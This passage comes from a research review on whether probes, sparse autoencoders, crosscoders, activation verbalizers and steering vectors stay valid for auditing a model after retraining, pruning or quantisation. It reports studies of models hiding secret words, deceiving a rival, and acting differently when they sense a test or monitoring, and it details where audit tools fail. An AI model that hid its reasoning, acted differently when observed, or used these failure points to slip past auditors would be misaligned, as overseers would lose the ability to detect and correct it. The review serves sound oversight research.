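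Reinforcement learning can also make an earlier probe less accurate, however. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed an Olmo 3 model while it learned to write code by reinforcement learning. Their prompts contain a list of names, each with an assigned task, then some distracting text, and finally a question about the task of one name. The probe predicts the right task from the activation at the end of the question. The accuracy of a probe fitted on the base model and then frozen fell at every checkpoint, from 0.864 to 0.714. A probe refitted at each checkpoint ended at 0.792.

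Refitting therefore avoided about half of the loss. Ravulapalli and Chadha say that their data don't support attributing the avoided half to rotation and the rest to lost information. In another of their measurements on the same model, refitted probes showed no trend over 2,400 steps. Their public release lacks the raw data for the step-by-step measurements, so others can't yet check them. The model's accuracy on the task also fell, from 0.590 to 0.510 on lists of ten names. Perhaps training on code did little to preserve this ability in its old form.

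### What the probe detects

Duan's four kinds of probe went through the same updates, with very different results.

| Property | Median AUC before | Median change | Fell by 0.05 or more, all updates | Fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | 82–86% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | 50–54% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | 28–31% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 8–12% |

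The last column is calculated from Duan's totals. A third of the comparisons for each property involve quantisation, which produced only 16 of the 768 large drops, so the rates for all updates understate the effect of fine-tuning. The ranges cover every possible split of those 16 drops among the properties.

Part of the ordering comes from the AUC scale. If the scores are Gaussian, a probe that starts at 0.993 has to lose about 35% of its separation between the classes before its AUC falls by 0.05, whereas a probe that starts at 0.848 has to lose only 19%. When the median AUC changes are converted into separation, the harmfulness, high-stakes and refusal-compliance probes all keep roughly 88 to 92% of it, and the privacy probes keep 69%. So the privacy probes are more fragile, but the other three types differ from one another much less than they appear to in the table.

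Duan gives two reasons why the privacy probes are fragile. First, whether a text contains a specific personal detail is a narrow question, and the model may encode the answer in directions with little variance, which fine-tuning can easily displace. Second, some of the adapters trained the model on handling personal information. The second reason can't be the main one, because in the repair experiment the privacy probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 after each of the three updates, two of which used safety data. Harmfulness probes were degraded mainly by safety training and lost only 0.017 after privacy training, but safety training did little harm to the refusal-compliance probes. Knowing the topic of the new training data is evidently not enough to tell which probes will fail.

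Duan's most stable probes, which were for refusal-compliance, used prompts from XSTest, as did Tsatsos's study. The two studies agree on those prompts, so part of their apparent conflict comes from the choice of test.

A probe may also keep working only because it relies on the words of the prompt. On XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, Tsatsos's best text-only classifier had an AUC of 0.728, well below the probes' 0.878 to 0.931. On OR-Bench, the weakest probe was only slightly better than the text-only classifier, at 0.669 against 0.640. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning on a small number of examples had compromised its safety behaviour. Across four depths and three such attacks, a frozen probe for harmful prompts had an AUC of 0.824 to 0.942 on held-out prompts, but a classifier that used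 only the words reached 0.813, so the probe added little at the lower end of its range.

A text-only classifier can't easily explain a probe's success at predicting what a model associates with a name, because that association isn't in the prompt. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, studied questions that chat models usually refuse, such as the average IQ of a country's population. They gave the base model a neutral sentence that mentioned the country, and fitted a probe to predict the number the model would give if asked. Then they applied the probe to the chat model's activations and compared its predictions with the answers the chat model gave under a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round refusals). They tested two sizes of Gemma 2 and one Yi model.

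For many questions about countries and occupations, the base model's probe predicted the chat model's answers about as well as a probe fitted to the chat model. It often did much worse for political figures and invented names, and Shrivastava and Holtzman say only that probes "sometimes transfer". Their measure is generous because they report the correlation at the best layer, and shifting or scaling all the predictions doesn't change a correlation. But it is also strict, because if post-training changed the model's answer to a question, the old probe would miss the change even if the activations had stayed the same. In many of the failures, a probe fitted to the chat model also did badly, so there may have been little to transfer.

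### Where the probe reads

A model's activations at the words of a request mostly represent the request. At the last token before the answer, they also help determine the model's next word, which post-training changes. A frozen probe might therefore keep working for longer on the request's words than on that last token.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested whether probes transfer between a base model and its post-trained version, using six such pairs. The probes classified German texts as written by a person or an AI. Laubrock fitted one set of probes to the average activation over the text and another to the activation at the last token of the prompt, then applied each probe to the other checkpoint of the same model and measured the loss in d′, the separation between the classes.

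On the text, probes from the other checkpoint lost at most 0.15 in separation on average at any depth. At the last token, the loss grew with depth and averaged between 0.7 and 1.9 in the top third of the layers. For a probe that starts with a separation of 2.5 and an AUC of 0.96, a loss of 0.15 would lower the AUC to 0.95, a loss of 0.7 would lower it to 0.90, and a loss of 1.9 would lower it to 0.66.

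Laubrock also copied activations from one checkpoint to another halfway up the network. For summaries of textbook chapters, the answers of the base version of Apertus separated human from AI texts with a d′ of 0.43, and supervised fine-tuning reduced this to about zero. Copying the base model's activations at the tokens after the text into the fine-tuned model restored d′ to 0.41, but copying the activations at the tokens of the text itself had no such effect. In this model at least, the relevant difference at that depth was in the activations after the text.

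The small loss on the text is weaker evidence than it looks. On two of the three text collections, most probes already had the highest score the method can measure, so some loss could have gone unnoticed. The third collection, short chat messages, left more room for a loss, and the largest loss there was 0.16. Laubrock also standardised each checkpoint with its own averages and standard deviations, which removes many shifts and changes of scale that would affect a truly frozen probe. Classifiers based on word frequencies did at least as well as the probes on the text, so those probes may have relied on its vocabulary.

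Refitting the probe did not always solve the problem at the last token. In four of the six model families, the refitted last-token probe was less accurate on the post-trained model for at least one collection, with d′ up to 0.90 lower. Some of the information had either been lost or become harder to recover with a linear probe.

Token position could help explain why Duan and Tsatsos disagree. Duan's probes read a single token, the last one in the chat format before the model's answer, while Tsatsos averaged eight tokens, most of which are words of the request itself. The probe that decayed in Ravulapalli and Chadha's experiment also read the last token before an answer. However, most of Duan's refusal-compliance probes still worked even though they read the same token as the privacy probes, which is evidence against this explanation.

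Probes that read the model's own answers may degrade more than probes that read the prompt. In a small check with twelve comparisons, Duan found that they lost 0.082 in AUC, compared with 0.030 for prompt probes. This matters for properties such as deception, which auditors often have to look for in what the model writes.

### Ranking and the fixed threshold

Nearly all of these results concern how well a probe ranks examples, and ranking can stay accurate even when the probe's original threshold no longer works. Shire and Kim applied Duan's criteria to their 18 comparisons and found that no probe counted as stale, even though the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved in eleven of them. Across all layers in their first set of updates, an alarm built from two of Duan's criteria caught only 1.9% of changes that large.

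Duan recorded recall at a 1% false-positive rate, but did not measure false positives at a frozen threshold. The high-stakes probes lost a median of 12 percentage points of recall, although their AUC fell by only 0.014. The privacy probes lost a median of 7 points, and their AUC fell by 0.089. An auditor who needs few false alarms could therefore rank the probes differently from one who goes by AUC. These recall figures are noisy because most properties had about 150 negative test prompts, so a 1% rate depends on the one or two that score highest.

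A probe's AUC can hold nearly steady after a model is retrained while its false positive rate rises. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench requests that sound harmful but are benign on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. Their AUC on OR-Bench never fell by more than 0.015.

Changing the prompts can hurt a threshold's performance more than changing the model. Tsatsos chose a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but on the same base models it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Testing the new checkpoint on the old prompts would not reveal this problem.

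Probes that predict a quantity have a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues added random noise to an Olmo checkpoint's weights, which cut its average benchmark score from 0.50 to 0.29. Their probe predicted a fall from 0.52 to 0.46, less than a third of the actual decline. It still ranked the questions almost as well as before, with an AUC of 0.76 instead of 0.79.

### What the studies can't separate

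| Study | Change to the model | What the probe detects | Where it reads | Result for the frozen probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan | Light fine-tuning of chat models | Four properties of the prompt | Last token before the answer | 45% lose at least 0.05 AUC |
| Tsatsos | Base to chat or distilled model | Unsafe requests | Last eight tokens of the request | AUC changes by −0.011 to +0.027 |
| Shrivastava and Holtzman | Base to chat model | Answers that the model would refuse to give | Last token of a neutral sentence | Good for some topics, poor for others |
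| Ravulapalli and Chadha | Reinforcement learning on code | Which task belongs to a name | Last token before the answer | Accuracy falls from 0.864 to 0.714 |
| Laubrock | Base to post-trained model | AI authorship | The text, or the last token before the answer | Small loss on the text, large loss at the last token |
| Liu and colleagues | Further pretraining | Whether the model will answer correctly | All layers | AUC falls from 0.764 to 0.751 |

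Some of these studies change one factor and hold the others nearly constant. Duan's results show that quantisation is safer than fine-tuning. They also show that privacy probes are more fragile than the rest when the model, update, layer and token are the same. Laubrock's results show that position matters when the property stays the same, although the probes on the text also benefited from averaging over many tokens.

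Comparisons between studies are much harder to interpret, because Duan and Tsatsos used different models, kinds of training, prompts, formats, tokens and layers. The choice of layer probably doesn't explain why Tsatsos's probes survived, since a simpler probe that Tsatsos tried at every layer never lost more than 0.030. It also doesn't seem to matter much that Duan started from chat models. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study in which updates to a post-trained model moved a frozen threshold less than updates to a base model did, which is the opposite of what would explain Duan's losses. The property being probed, the token and the chat format remain plausible explanations, but the existing data aren't enough to distinguish them.

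A refitted probe is an imperfect standard, which also makes it hard to tell how much of a frozen probe's loss comes from the model. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) fitted probes for truth on trials in which a model dealt with an ally, then tested them on trials with a rival, whom it sometimes deceived. With one version of the prompt, a refitted probe and a frozen one both scored 1.000 on the ally trials, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. This is probably because the model is honest with its ally, so a probe can fit the ally trials perfectly by detecting what the model is about to say instead of what is true. When a frozen and a refitted probe disagree, the frozen one isn't necessarily wrong.

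Researchers could settle some of this without training any new models. They could fit Duan's privacy and harmfulness probes on Tsatsos's base models and apply them to the same eight successors, with and without chat formatting, reading both the words of the request and the last token before the answer. If the privacy probes failed at both positions, the property being probed would be the better explanation. If they failed only at the last token, an auditor could make many probes more durable by reading a few tokens earlier.

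## Do sparse dictionaries and activation verbalizers carry over to a retrained model?

An auditor who doubts an old probe can refit it from a few hundred labelled prompts. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and activation verbalizers require far more training, so auditors have a stronger reason to reuse them. *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) used 800 million tokens to train an SAE for one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. Retraining the model can also invalidate more of an old SAE than of an old probe, because the SAE's tens of thousands of features have labels based on the earlier checkpoint.

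### How researchers measure transfer

Most studies ask whether the old SAE can still reconstruct the new model's activations. If x is an activation, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it and x̄ is the average activation, then

variance unexplained = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the SAE does no better than always guessing the average. Some studies report variance explained, which is 1 minus this number.

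A second measure tests whether the reconstruction keeps what the model needs to predict text. The researcher replaces the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, lets the model continue from there, and records its loss, which is higher when it predicts the next token badly. Then

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_clean)

where L_clean is the model's ordinary loss and L_zero is its loss when the researcher replaces the activations with zeros. Studies also report the average number of active features per token. A large change in that number suggests that the encoder is receiving activations unlike those in its training data.

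Loss recovered makes almost any SAE look good because its baseline is the model with the residual stream zeroed, which performs terribly. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the loss is 10.37 with the stream zeroed (L_zero) and 1.70 for the unmodified model (L_clean). An SAE that raised the loss to 2.70, a severe deterioration, would still recover 88%. Kissane and colleagues call this baseline very unrealistic.

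### Base-model dictionaries on chat models

For three small models of the time, Kissane and colleagues trained one SAE on the base model and another on the chat model built from it. The table shows how both SAEs performed on the chat model's activations from ordinary web text.

| Chat model | SAE trained on | Loss recovered | Variance explained | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Chat model | 99.01% | 69.2% | 101 |
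| | Base model | 98.85% | 60.9% | 126 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Chat model | 95.75% | 76.1% | 27 |
| | Base model | 97.64% | 59.2% | 18 |
| Gemma v1 2B | Chat model | 99.40% | 79.1% | 60 |
| | Base model | 25.32% | −1499% | 219 |

On Mistral, the old SAE did almost as well as the new one, at least by loss recovered. On Qwen, the old SAE recovered more loss than the new one but explained 17 percentage points less variance, so which SAE looks better depends on the measure. On Gemma, transfer failed completely. The old SAE's errors were about sixteen times as large as those from guessing the average, a failure that an auditor would at least notice. Kissane and colleagues attribute it to the unusually large difference between the weights of Gemma's base and chat versions.

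These figures exclude tokens with abnormally large activations, such as the marker that opens a text and some newlines. Such tokens make up about 0.2% of tokens in Mistral's chat model, but including them cuts the variance that the base SAE explains from 60.9% to 32.2%.

The kind of text seems to matter at least as much as the checkpoint. When Kissane and colleagues switched from web text to answers written by Mistral's chat model, even the chat model's own SAE explained only 54.4% of the variance, and the base model's SAE explained 49.7%. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) measured the two effects separately in six newer models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Switching the base model's input from web text to conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model then added another 2 to 3%. The Qwen2.5 models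 showed hardly any loss, perhaps because their base versions had already been trained on many conversations.

### One feature among thousands

An auditor usually needs a few particular features, and average reconstruction reveals very little about any one of them. Suppose a feature for deception is active on one token in 1,000 and, when active, accounts for 10% of a typical activation's squared distance from the average. If the old SAE loses this feature entirely, the unexplained variance rises by 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.01 percentage points. A rise of 2 points could come from losing 200 such features or from slightly worse reconstruction of every feature.

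*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and Nanda, 2024) describes a real example. It compares two SAEs trained on the same small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, one with web text and the other with chatbot conversations. On conversations, the web-text SAE looked only slightly worse than the conversation SAE, recovering 95% of the loss instead of 96% and explaining 75% of the variance instead of 81%.

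They then tried to use each SAE's features to rebuild the model's refusal direction, which is the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing this direction stops the model from refusing. The web-text SAE needed more than 32 features to rebuild it better than a single feature of the conversation SAE did. The web-text SAE's closest feature seemed to respond to any mention of harm, including words such as "bomb". Harmful requests are probably too rare in web text for an SAE to learn a feature for them.

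Both of those SAEs were trained on the current checkpoint, so staleness can't explain the difference. An SAE trained on the base model using conversations rebuilt the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model using web text. An auditor who trains a new SAE for every checkpoint but always uses generic text may gain little. The experiment covers only one tiny model, with one SAE per condition, but it shows that two SAEs with similar averages can differ greatly on a feature that matters for safety.

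### Feature drift

The simplest explanation for why base-model SAEs transfer is that fine-tuning barely changes activations. To test this, Galichin and colleagues ran the same web text through base and chat models and kept only the tokens whose base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13 to 17% of the total.

Even on these tokens, the base SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations fairly well. Its squared error was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations, so it partly captured the change. But it used a different set of features. This is feature drift, in which old features fire in new contexts. The number of features active in both models, divided by the number active in either, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Each activation switches on 100 features in these SAEs, so between 18 and 67 of them stayed the same.

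Drift can make an auditor's list of features obsolete even if the SAE still works. In Gemma-2-2B, Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 features whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless requests, once for the base model and again for the chat model. Only 5 features appeared on both lists. Removing a direction built from the chat model's list cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from nearly all to about 10%, while removing one built from the base model's list cut it only to about 70%. Part of the mismatch may come from formatting, since the chat model's prompts used a chat template and the base model's didn't. But an auditor who had chosen features on the base model would have faced the same change of format.

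Researchers can measure drift by running each checkpoint's activations through the same frozen SAE. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) defines a feature's drift as its average activation at the last checkpoint minus its average at the first. It also tracks the feature's firing rate, the share of examples on which it is active. Both measures are necessary because the average stays the same if a feature fires twice as often at half the strength.

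In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) tracked drift during training by fine-tuning separate copies of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks, with 2,000 examples for three of them and 50 for tool calling. Chopra read the activations with SAEs that Google had trained on the original model. The table compares activations before and after fine-tuning, first directly and then as lists of feature strengths from the largest SAE.

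| Fine-tuning task | Cosine of activations, layer 22 | Cosine of features, layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.873 |

The activations look almost unchanged, but the features change a great deal, especially near the end of the network. Much of this change happens early in retraining. On the inference task, the cosine similarity of the layer 22 features had already fallen to 0.740 after 400 examples.

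The contrast partly reflects how the two cosines work. Activations at a layer usually share a large common component, which keeps their cosine high even when other components change. Small changes in the activations can also push SAE features across their thresholds, switching them on or off. A comparison with random changes of the same size would show how much of the fall is specific to fine-tuning. A low cosine doesn't necessarily mean the SAE is out of date, because a feature should change if the model now represents something different.

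### Pruned models

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero so that it takes less compute to run. Like retraining, it changes the weights, but it doesn't teach the model anything new. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili pruned half the weights in the attention and feed-forward layers of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B (*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, 2025). On the pruned models, SAEs trained on the original models were only slightly worse than SAEs trained on the pruned ones.

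*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports an even smaller loss for Gemma 3 1B. The model's published SAE left 1.1% of the variance unexplained before pruning and 2.4% after the Wanda method removed half the weights. Wanda chooses which weights to remove by their size and the size of their typical inputs. Removing the smallest weights regardless of their inputs raised the unexplained variance to 7.7% and cut active features per token from 11.4 to 4.5. Borobia and colleagues conclude that people who prune with Wanda can keep using their existing SAEs.

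That advice relies too much on reconstruction, because an SAE can reconstruct the activations of a model that hardly functions. After Wanda removed half of Gemma 3 1B's weights, the model could barely predict text, and its perplexity (lower is better) rose from 64 to 34,020. The same pruning raised Llama 3.2 1B's perplexity only from 18 to 53, but Borobia and colleagues had no published SAE for that model.

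They also trained new SAEs on the pruned models and matched their features to those of the original SAEs. When they switched off features one at a time, the 100 that best survived pruning had no more effect on the model's output than the 100 that survived worst. An auditor therefore couldn't tell from the number of surviving features whether the important ones were among them.

### Concepts with no entry in the dictionary

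Retraining can do something that pruning can't, which is to give the model a new concept. Suppose that whenever this concept is present, the retrained model adds a new vector u, with strength a, to its activation:

x′ = x + a·u

An SAE can only output sums of its stored vectors. If none of them points along u, the term a·u ends up in the reconstruction error x′ − x̂, where an auditor reading the list of active features won't see it. If u partly overlaps with some stored vectors, a few old features may fire weakly, under labels unrelated to the new concept. In either case, the unexplained variance barely changes if the concept is rare.

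*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* gives evidence that the error can contain traces of fine-tuning. The study split activations of Pythia language models into the SAE's reconstruction and the remaining error, then trained detectors on each to tell whether a document was in the fine-tuning data. Detectors trained on the reconstruction were weaker, and those trained on the error recovered much of what was missing. Memorising a document is different from learning a concept such as a hidden goal, but in both cases an auditor who looked only at the features would miss information about the fine-tuning.

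It is uncertain how often post-training creates new concepts. Galichin and colleagues argue that it mostly reuses old ones, and their refusal experiment is good evidence for one behaviour. The 64 features from the chat model's list captured only about a quarter of the refusal direction, measured by squared length. Yet removing only that part disabled refusal about as well as removing the whole direction, so what the old SAE missed didn't matter much for refusal. But a fixed dictionary is poorly suited to settling the general question, because it cannot show a concept it has no feature for.

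### Crosscoders

An auditor can't reliably find new concepts by training a second SAE on the new checkpoint and looking for features that the old one doesn't have, because SAEs trained on the same model also learn different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared SAEs trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting weights, and found that they shared just 30% of their features. Most of the features that looked new would be due to randomness in SAE training, and the auditor would also have to label the new dictionary from scratch.

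A crosscoder avoids this problem by fitting one dictionary to both checkpoints at once. For each token, it reads the activations of both models and computes a single list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on. Each feature has two stored vectors, one per model, and the crosscoder reconstructs the two activations separately:

old model: x̂ = Σ fⱼ·dⱼ(old) + constant

new model: x̂ = Σ fⱼ·dⱼ(new) + constant

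If a feature helps to reconstruct only the new model's activations, training should shrink its vector for the old model towards zero. Features with a long vector for the new model and a near-zero one for the old model are candidates for concepts that retraining introduced.

The original version of this method produced many false candidates, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. The original version keeps few features active by penalising each one in proportion to its strength times the combined length of its two vectors. This penalty can push a short old vector to zero even though the old model uses the concept. It also allows the crosscoder to split a shared concept into an old-only feature and a new-only feature without increasing the penalty, because the lengths add up to the same total. On the base and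 chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the method identified 3,176 features as chat-only, but most of them were not specific to the chat model.

Minder and colleagues got better results with a crosscoder that drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch of text. Splitting a concept into two features then uses up two of the limited places instead of one. Most of the chat-only features this crosscoder found were genuine and easy to interpret. For example, one responds to requests for harmful instructions and another to false statements by the user.

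Minder and colleagues also tested whether these features matter for behaviour. They took the 3,176 features that looked most specific to the chat model and split them into two halves by rank. They added each half to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from those of the unmodified chat model. Over nine tokens near the start of the answer, the top half closed 50% of the gap between the two models and the bottom half closed 6%.

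Crosscoders still miss much of what distinguishes the chat model from the base model, even though they are trained on both. When Minder and colleagues used every feature, they closed 78% of the gap between the two models near the start of the answer but only 59% over whole answers. Giving the base model the chat model's reconstruction error instead closed slightly more of the gap over whole answers than the features did.

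Minder and colleagues also say that their method can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now fires in different contexts. Their chat-only features are therefore compatible with Galichin and colleagues' view that fine-tuning mostly reuses what the model already had. The distinction may not matter much to an auditor, since an old label is unreliable either way.

### Activation verbalizers

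A verbalizer writes sentences, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of features. But it is trained on the activations of one checkpoint. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested whether natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which pair a verbalizer with a reconstructor, still work on fine-tuned versions of the original model. They used the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released for four open chat models.

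Blasi Núñez and colleagues scaled all activations to the same length, then calculated the share of variance that the reconstructions explained. They also measured how far fine-tuning had moved each activation:

activation shift = squared distance between the new and old activations / σ²

where σ² is the typical squared distance of the original model's activations from their average on neutral prompts. A shift of 1 means that fine-tuning moved an activation about as far as neutral prompts differ from the average.

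Most of the fine-tunes were "Taboo" models, which researchers had lightly trained to conceal a secret word. There were 20 secret words for each of the four original models. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested the Taboo models on ten neutral sentences, such as one about a train's departure, and on ten prompts designed to extract the word.

| Original model | Shift, neutral | Shift, secret-word prompts | Change in variance explained, neutral | Change, secret-word prompts |
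|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.088 | 0.300 | +0.091 | +0.101 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.097 | 0.263 | +0.045 | −0.019 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.101 | 0.516 | +0.048 | −0.045 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.177 | 0.720 | −0.075 | −0.309 |

Three of the four NLAs lost little or nothing. The two Gemma NLAs had small losses on secret-word prompts, but these weren't statistically significant for any single Taboo model. Four other light fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B, three of which had learned to give harmful advice, showed no significant change either.

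The original NLA was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had undergone heavier training. That model started from the same base model as Qwen2.5-7B but was then trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code, before its own instruction tuning.

The apparent improvements may not reflect better descriptions. Blasi Núñez and colleagues divided by the same σ² for every fine-tune, so the score can also rise if fine-tuning makes activations more alike. The Llama result is less bad than it looks, because Llama's NLA started from a higher score and still explained about as much variance on the Taboo models as Qwen's NLA did on the original Qwen model.

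Activation shift doesn't fully predict how much an NLA degrades. On secret-word prompts, Gemma-3-27B had a shift of 0.516, but its NLA lost only 0.045 of variance explained. Llama's lost 0.28 per unit of shift, compared with at most 0.10 for the other models. Blasi Núñez and colleagues recommend measuring the shift as a quick check before reusing an NLA. This can show where to look, but the auditor still has to run the NLA to find out how much it has lost.

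As with SAEs, good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the description mentions what the auditor is looking for. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested this more directly by giving the verbalizer the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations. It named the secret word for most Taboo models. This is encouraging, but the secrets were ordinary words such as "moon" and "ship", which the original models already knew, so the test doesn't show that an old verbalizer can describe a concept the original model lacked. The verbalizer also produced false alarms. For Qwen, the word "book" turned up in 40% of the cases where the secret was a different word.

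The verbalizer did less well with the models that gave harmful advice. An AI agent that used the verbalizer's descriptions to work out what each model had learned scored 2.67 out of 5 on average. An agent that could only question the models scored 1.80, and one that used a specialised method for comparing activations scored 3.55. The descriptions usually began with the genre and format of the text and mentioned the harmful topic only in passing, if at all.

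### Neutral prompts and the fine-tune's own domain

On neutral prompts, the Llama NLA lost 0.075 of variance explained, a quarter of its loss on prompts related to the secret word. For the two Gemma models, the NLA appeared to improve on neutral prompts. An auditor who tested only with neutral prompts would underestimate the damage where the model had changed most. With only ten prompts of each type, the size of the difference is uncertain, but in all four models fine-tuning moved activations three to five times as far on the secret-word prompts as on neutral ones.

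Image models show a similar pattern. *Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift* took an SAE trained on the original CLIP, a model that links images and text, and applied it to versions lightly fine-tuned on other kinds of images. The SAE was less reliable the more those images differed from ImageNet's everyday photographs. The tests of language-model SAEs on web text may therefore overstate how well the SAEs work on whatever the fine-tuning targeted.

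If auditors know what the new training data contained, they can write test prompts on the same subjects. If they don't, they can run a large, varied set of prompts through both checkpoints and test the tool on the prompts whose activations shift most. They can calculate the shift without labels or running the NLA.

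## Do steering directions keep their effect after retraining?

Unlike tools that only read a model's activations, steering also depends on how later layers process the activations it changes. After retraining, a direction may still detect a concept but have a different effect, or none, on the model's behaviour when added to the activations.

Let h be the activation at the layer where an auditor intervenes, v a direction of length one, and B a measure of behaviour, such as the log-odds that the model refuses a request. If the auditor uses v as a probe, the score is v·h. If the auditor adds v to the activation with a small strength α, then

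change in B ≈ α (g·v)

where g is the gradient of B, which records how fast B changes with each entry of h. The probe's score doesn't depend on g. Suppose a developer retrains only the layers above the one where the auditor intervenes. Any given text still produces exactly the same h, so a frozen probe keeps exactly the same AUC. But g may now be at right angles to v, and then a small push has no effect.

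Real retraining usually changes every layer, but later weights clearly matter. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, studied directions that control refusal in three model families. Attention scores determine which tokens a model draws information from, and other weights determine what it copies from them. Freezing the attention scores reduced the effect of steering by only 8.83%, so most of the effect came through the copying weights and other parts of the network. If retraining changes those parts, the same steering direction can have a different effect.

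### Testing with a dead direction

Auditors use steering to find out whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Anthropic did this with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers used pairs of contrasting prompts to calculate three vectors, for awareness of being tested, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. They subtracted these vectors from the model's activations during automated audits, at roughly the highest strength that didn't cause garbled output. As controls, they used vectors from unrelated pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

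Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, with the largest increase in cooperation with human misuse. Deception increased slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The steered model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

If steering had left the behaviour unchanged, either the behaviour didn't depend on the model's belief that it was being tested, or the direction no longer affected the behaviour it used to control. An auditor might have wrongly concluded the first. The control vectors can't rule out the second, because a direction that has lost its effect should change the behaviour about as much as an unrelated one. They help auditors avoid attributing the general disruption from steering to the concept.

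In Anthropic's experiment, steering made the model mention being tested less often, so the vectors affected something related to test awareness in that version. This is limited evidence that they worked, because a direction might suppress talk about tests without suppressing recognition of them. Such evidence is also hard to get from a model that rarely mentions tests.

### Transfer within model families

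Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve a model's mathematics. They trained one vector per layer and left the model's own weights unchanged. They then took the vectors from one model, the donor, and added them to a related model, the recipient. If A is the recipient's accuracy, then

normalised gain = (A with donor's vectors − A without vectors) / (A with its own vectors − A without vectors)

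A gain of 1 means the donor's vectors help as much as the recipient's own, and a gain of 0 means they don't help at all.

| Family | Base to Instruct | Instruct to base | Base to Math | Math to base | Instruct to Math | Math to Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.05 | −0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.28 | – | – | – | – |

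Steering vectors kept between 55% and 94% of their effect when moved from a base model to its chat version, which is the transfer auditors would most often make. They kept only about a third when moved from a base model to its Math version. In the 7B Qwen family, vectors from the Instruct model barely helped the Math model, and vectors from the Math model made the Instruct model worse.

Sinii and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning largely preserves the directions. That is reasonable for the move from base to chat models, but the median gain across all fourteen pairs is only 0.34. Some of the transferred gain may also have a simple cause. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector trained only at the last layer mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To", and adding that word to the prompt produced about three quarters of the vector's gain. A direction for something like deception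 may not work in such a simple way.

Maruyama and Pace came closer to an auditor's situation in an exploratory study of Olmo 3 7B. They always steered the final chat model but took the directions from different checkpoints. Each direction was the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts at layer 15. Directions from late in pretraining modestly changed how often the model refused, while directions from any post-training checkpoint changed it much more. A direction computed just after supervised fine-tuning therefore still worked after the remaining training stages.

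How well a direction detected harm didn't predict this difference. On the original test prompts, directions from nearly every checkpoint had an AUC of about 0.9 or more, even near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing. The directions were probably picking up individual words, since AUC at early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 when Maruyama and Pace had the prompts reworded. The steering results come from one model and measure refusal, not the model's representation of harm.

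### Steering at different stages of pretraining

A model's response to steering can also develop during training. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested this on Pythia models, using the same kind of name-and-task prompts as in their reinforcement learning experiment. When a model gave the wrong task, they added a vector half as long as the activation, pointing from the model's answer towards a target answer. They supplied the correct answer as the target in one condition and let a probe choose the target in another. As a control, they added a random vector of the same length.

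| Model | Training step | Errors | Repaired with correct target | Repaired with probe's target | Repaired with random vector |
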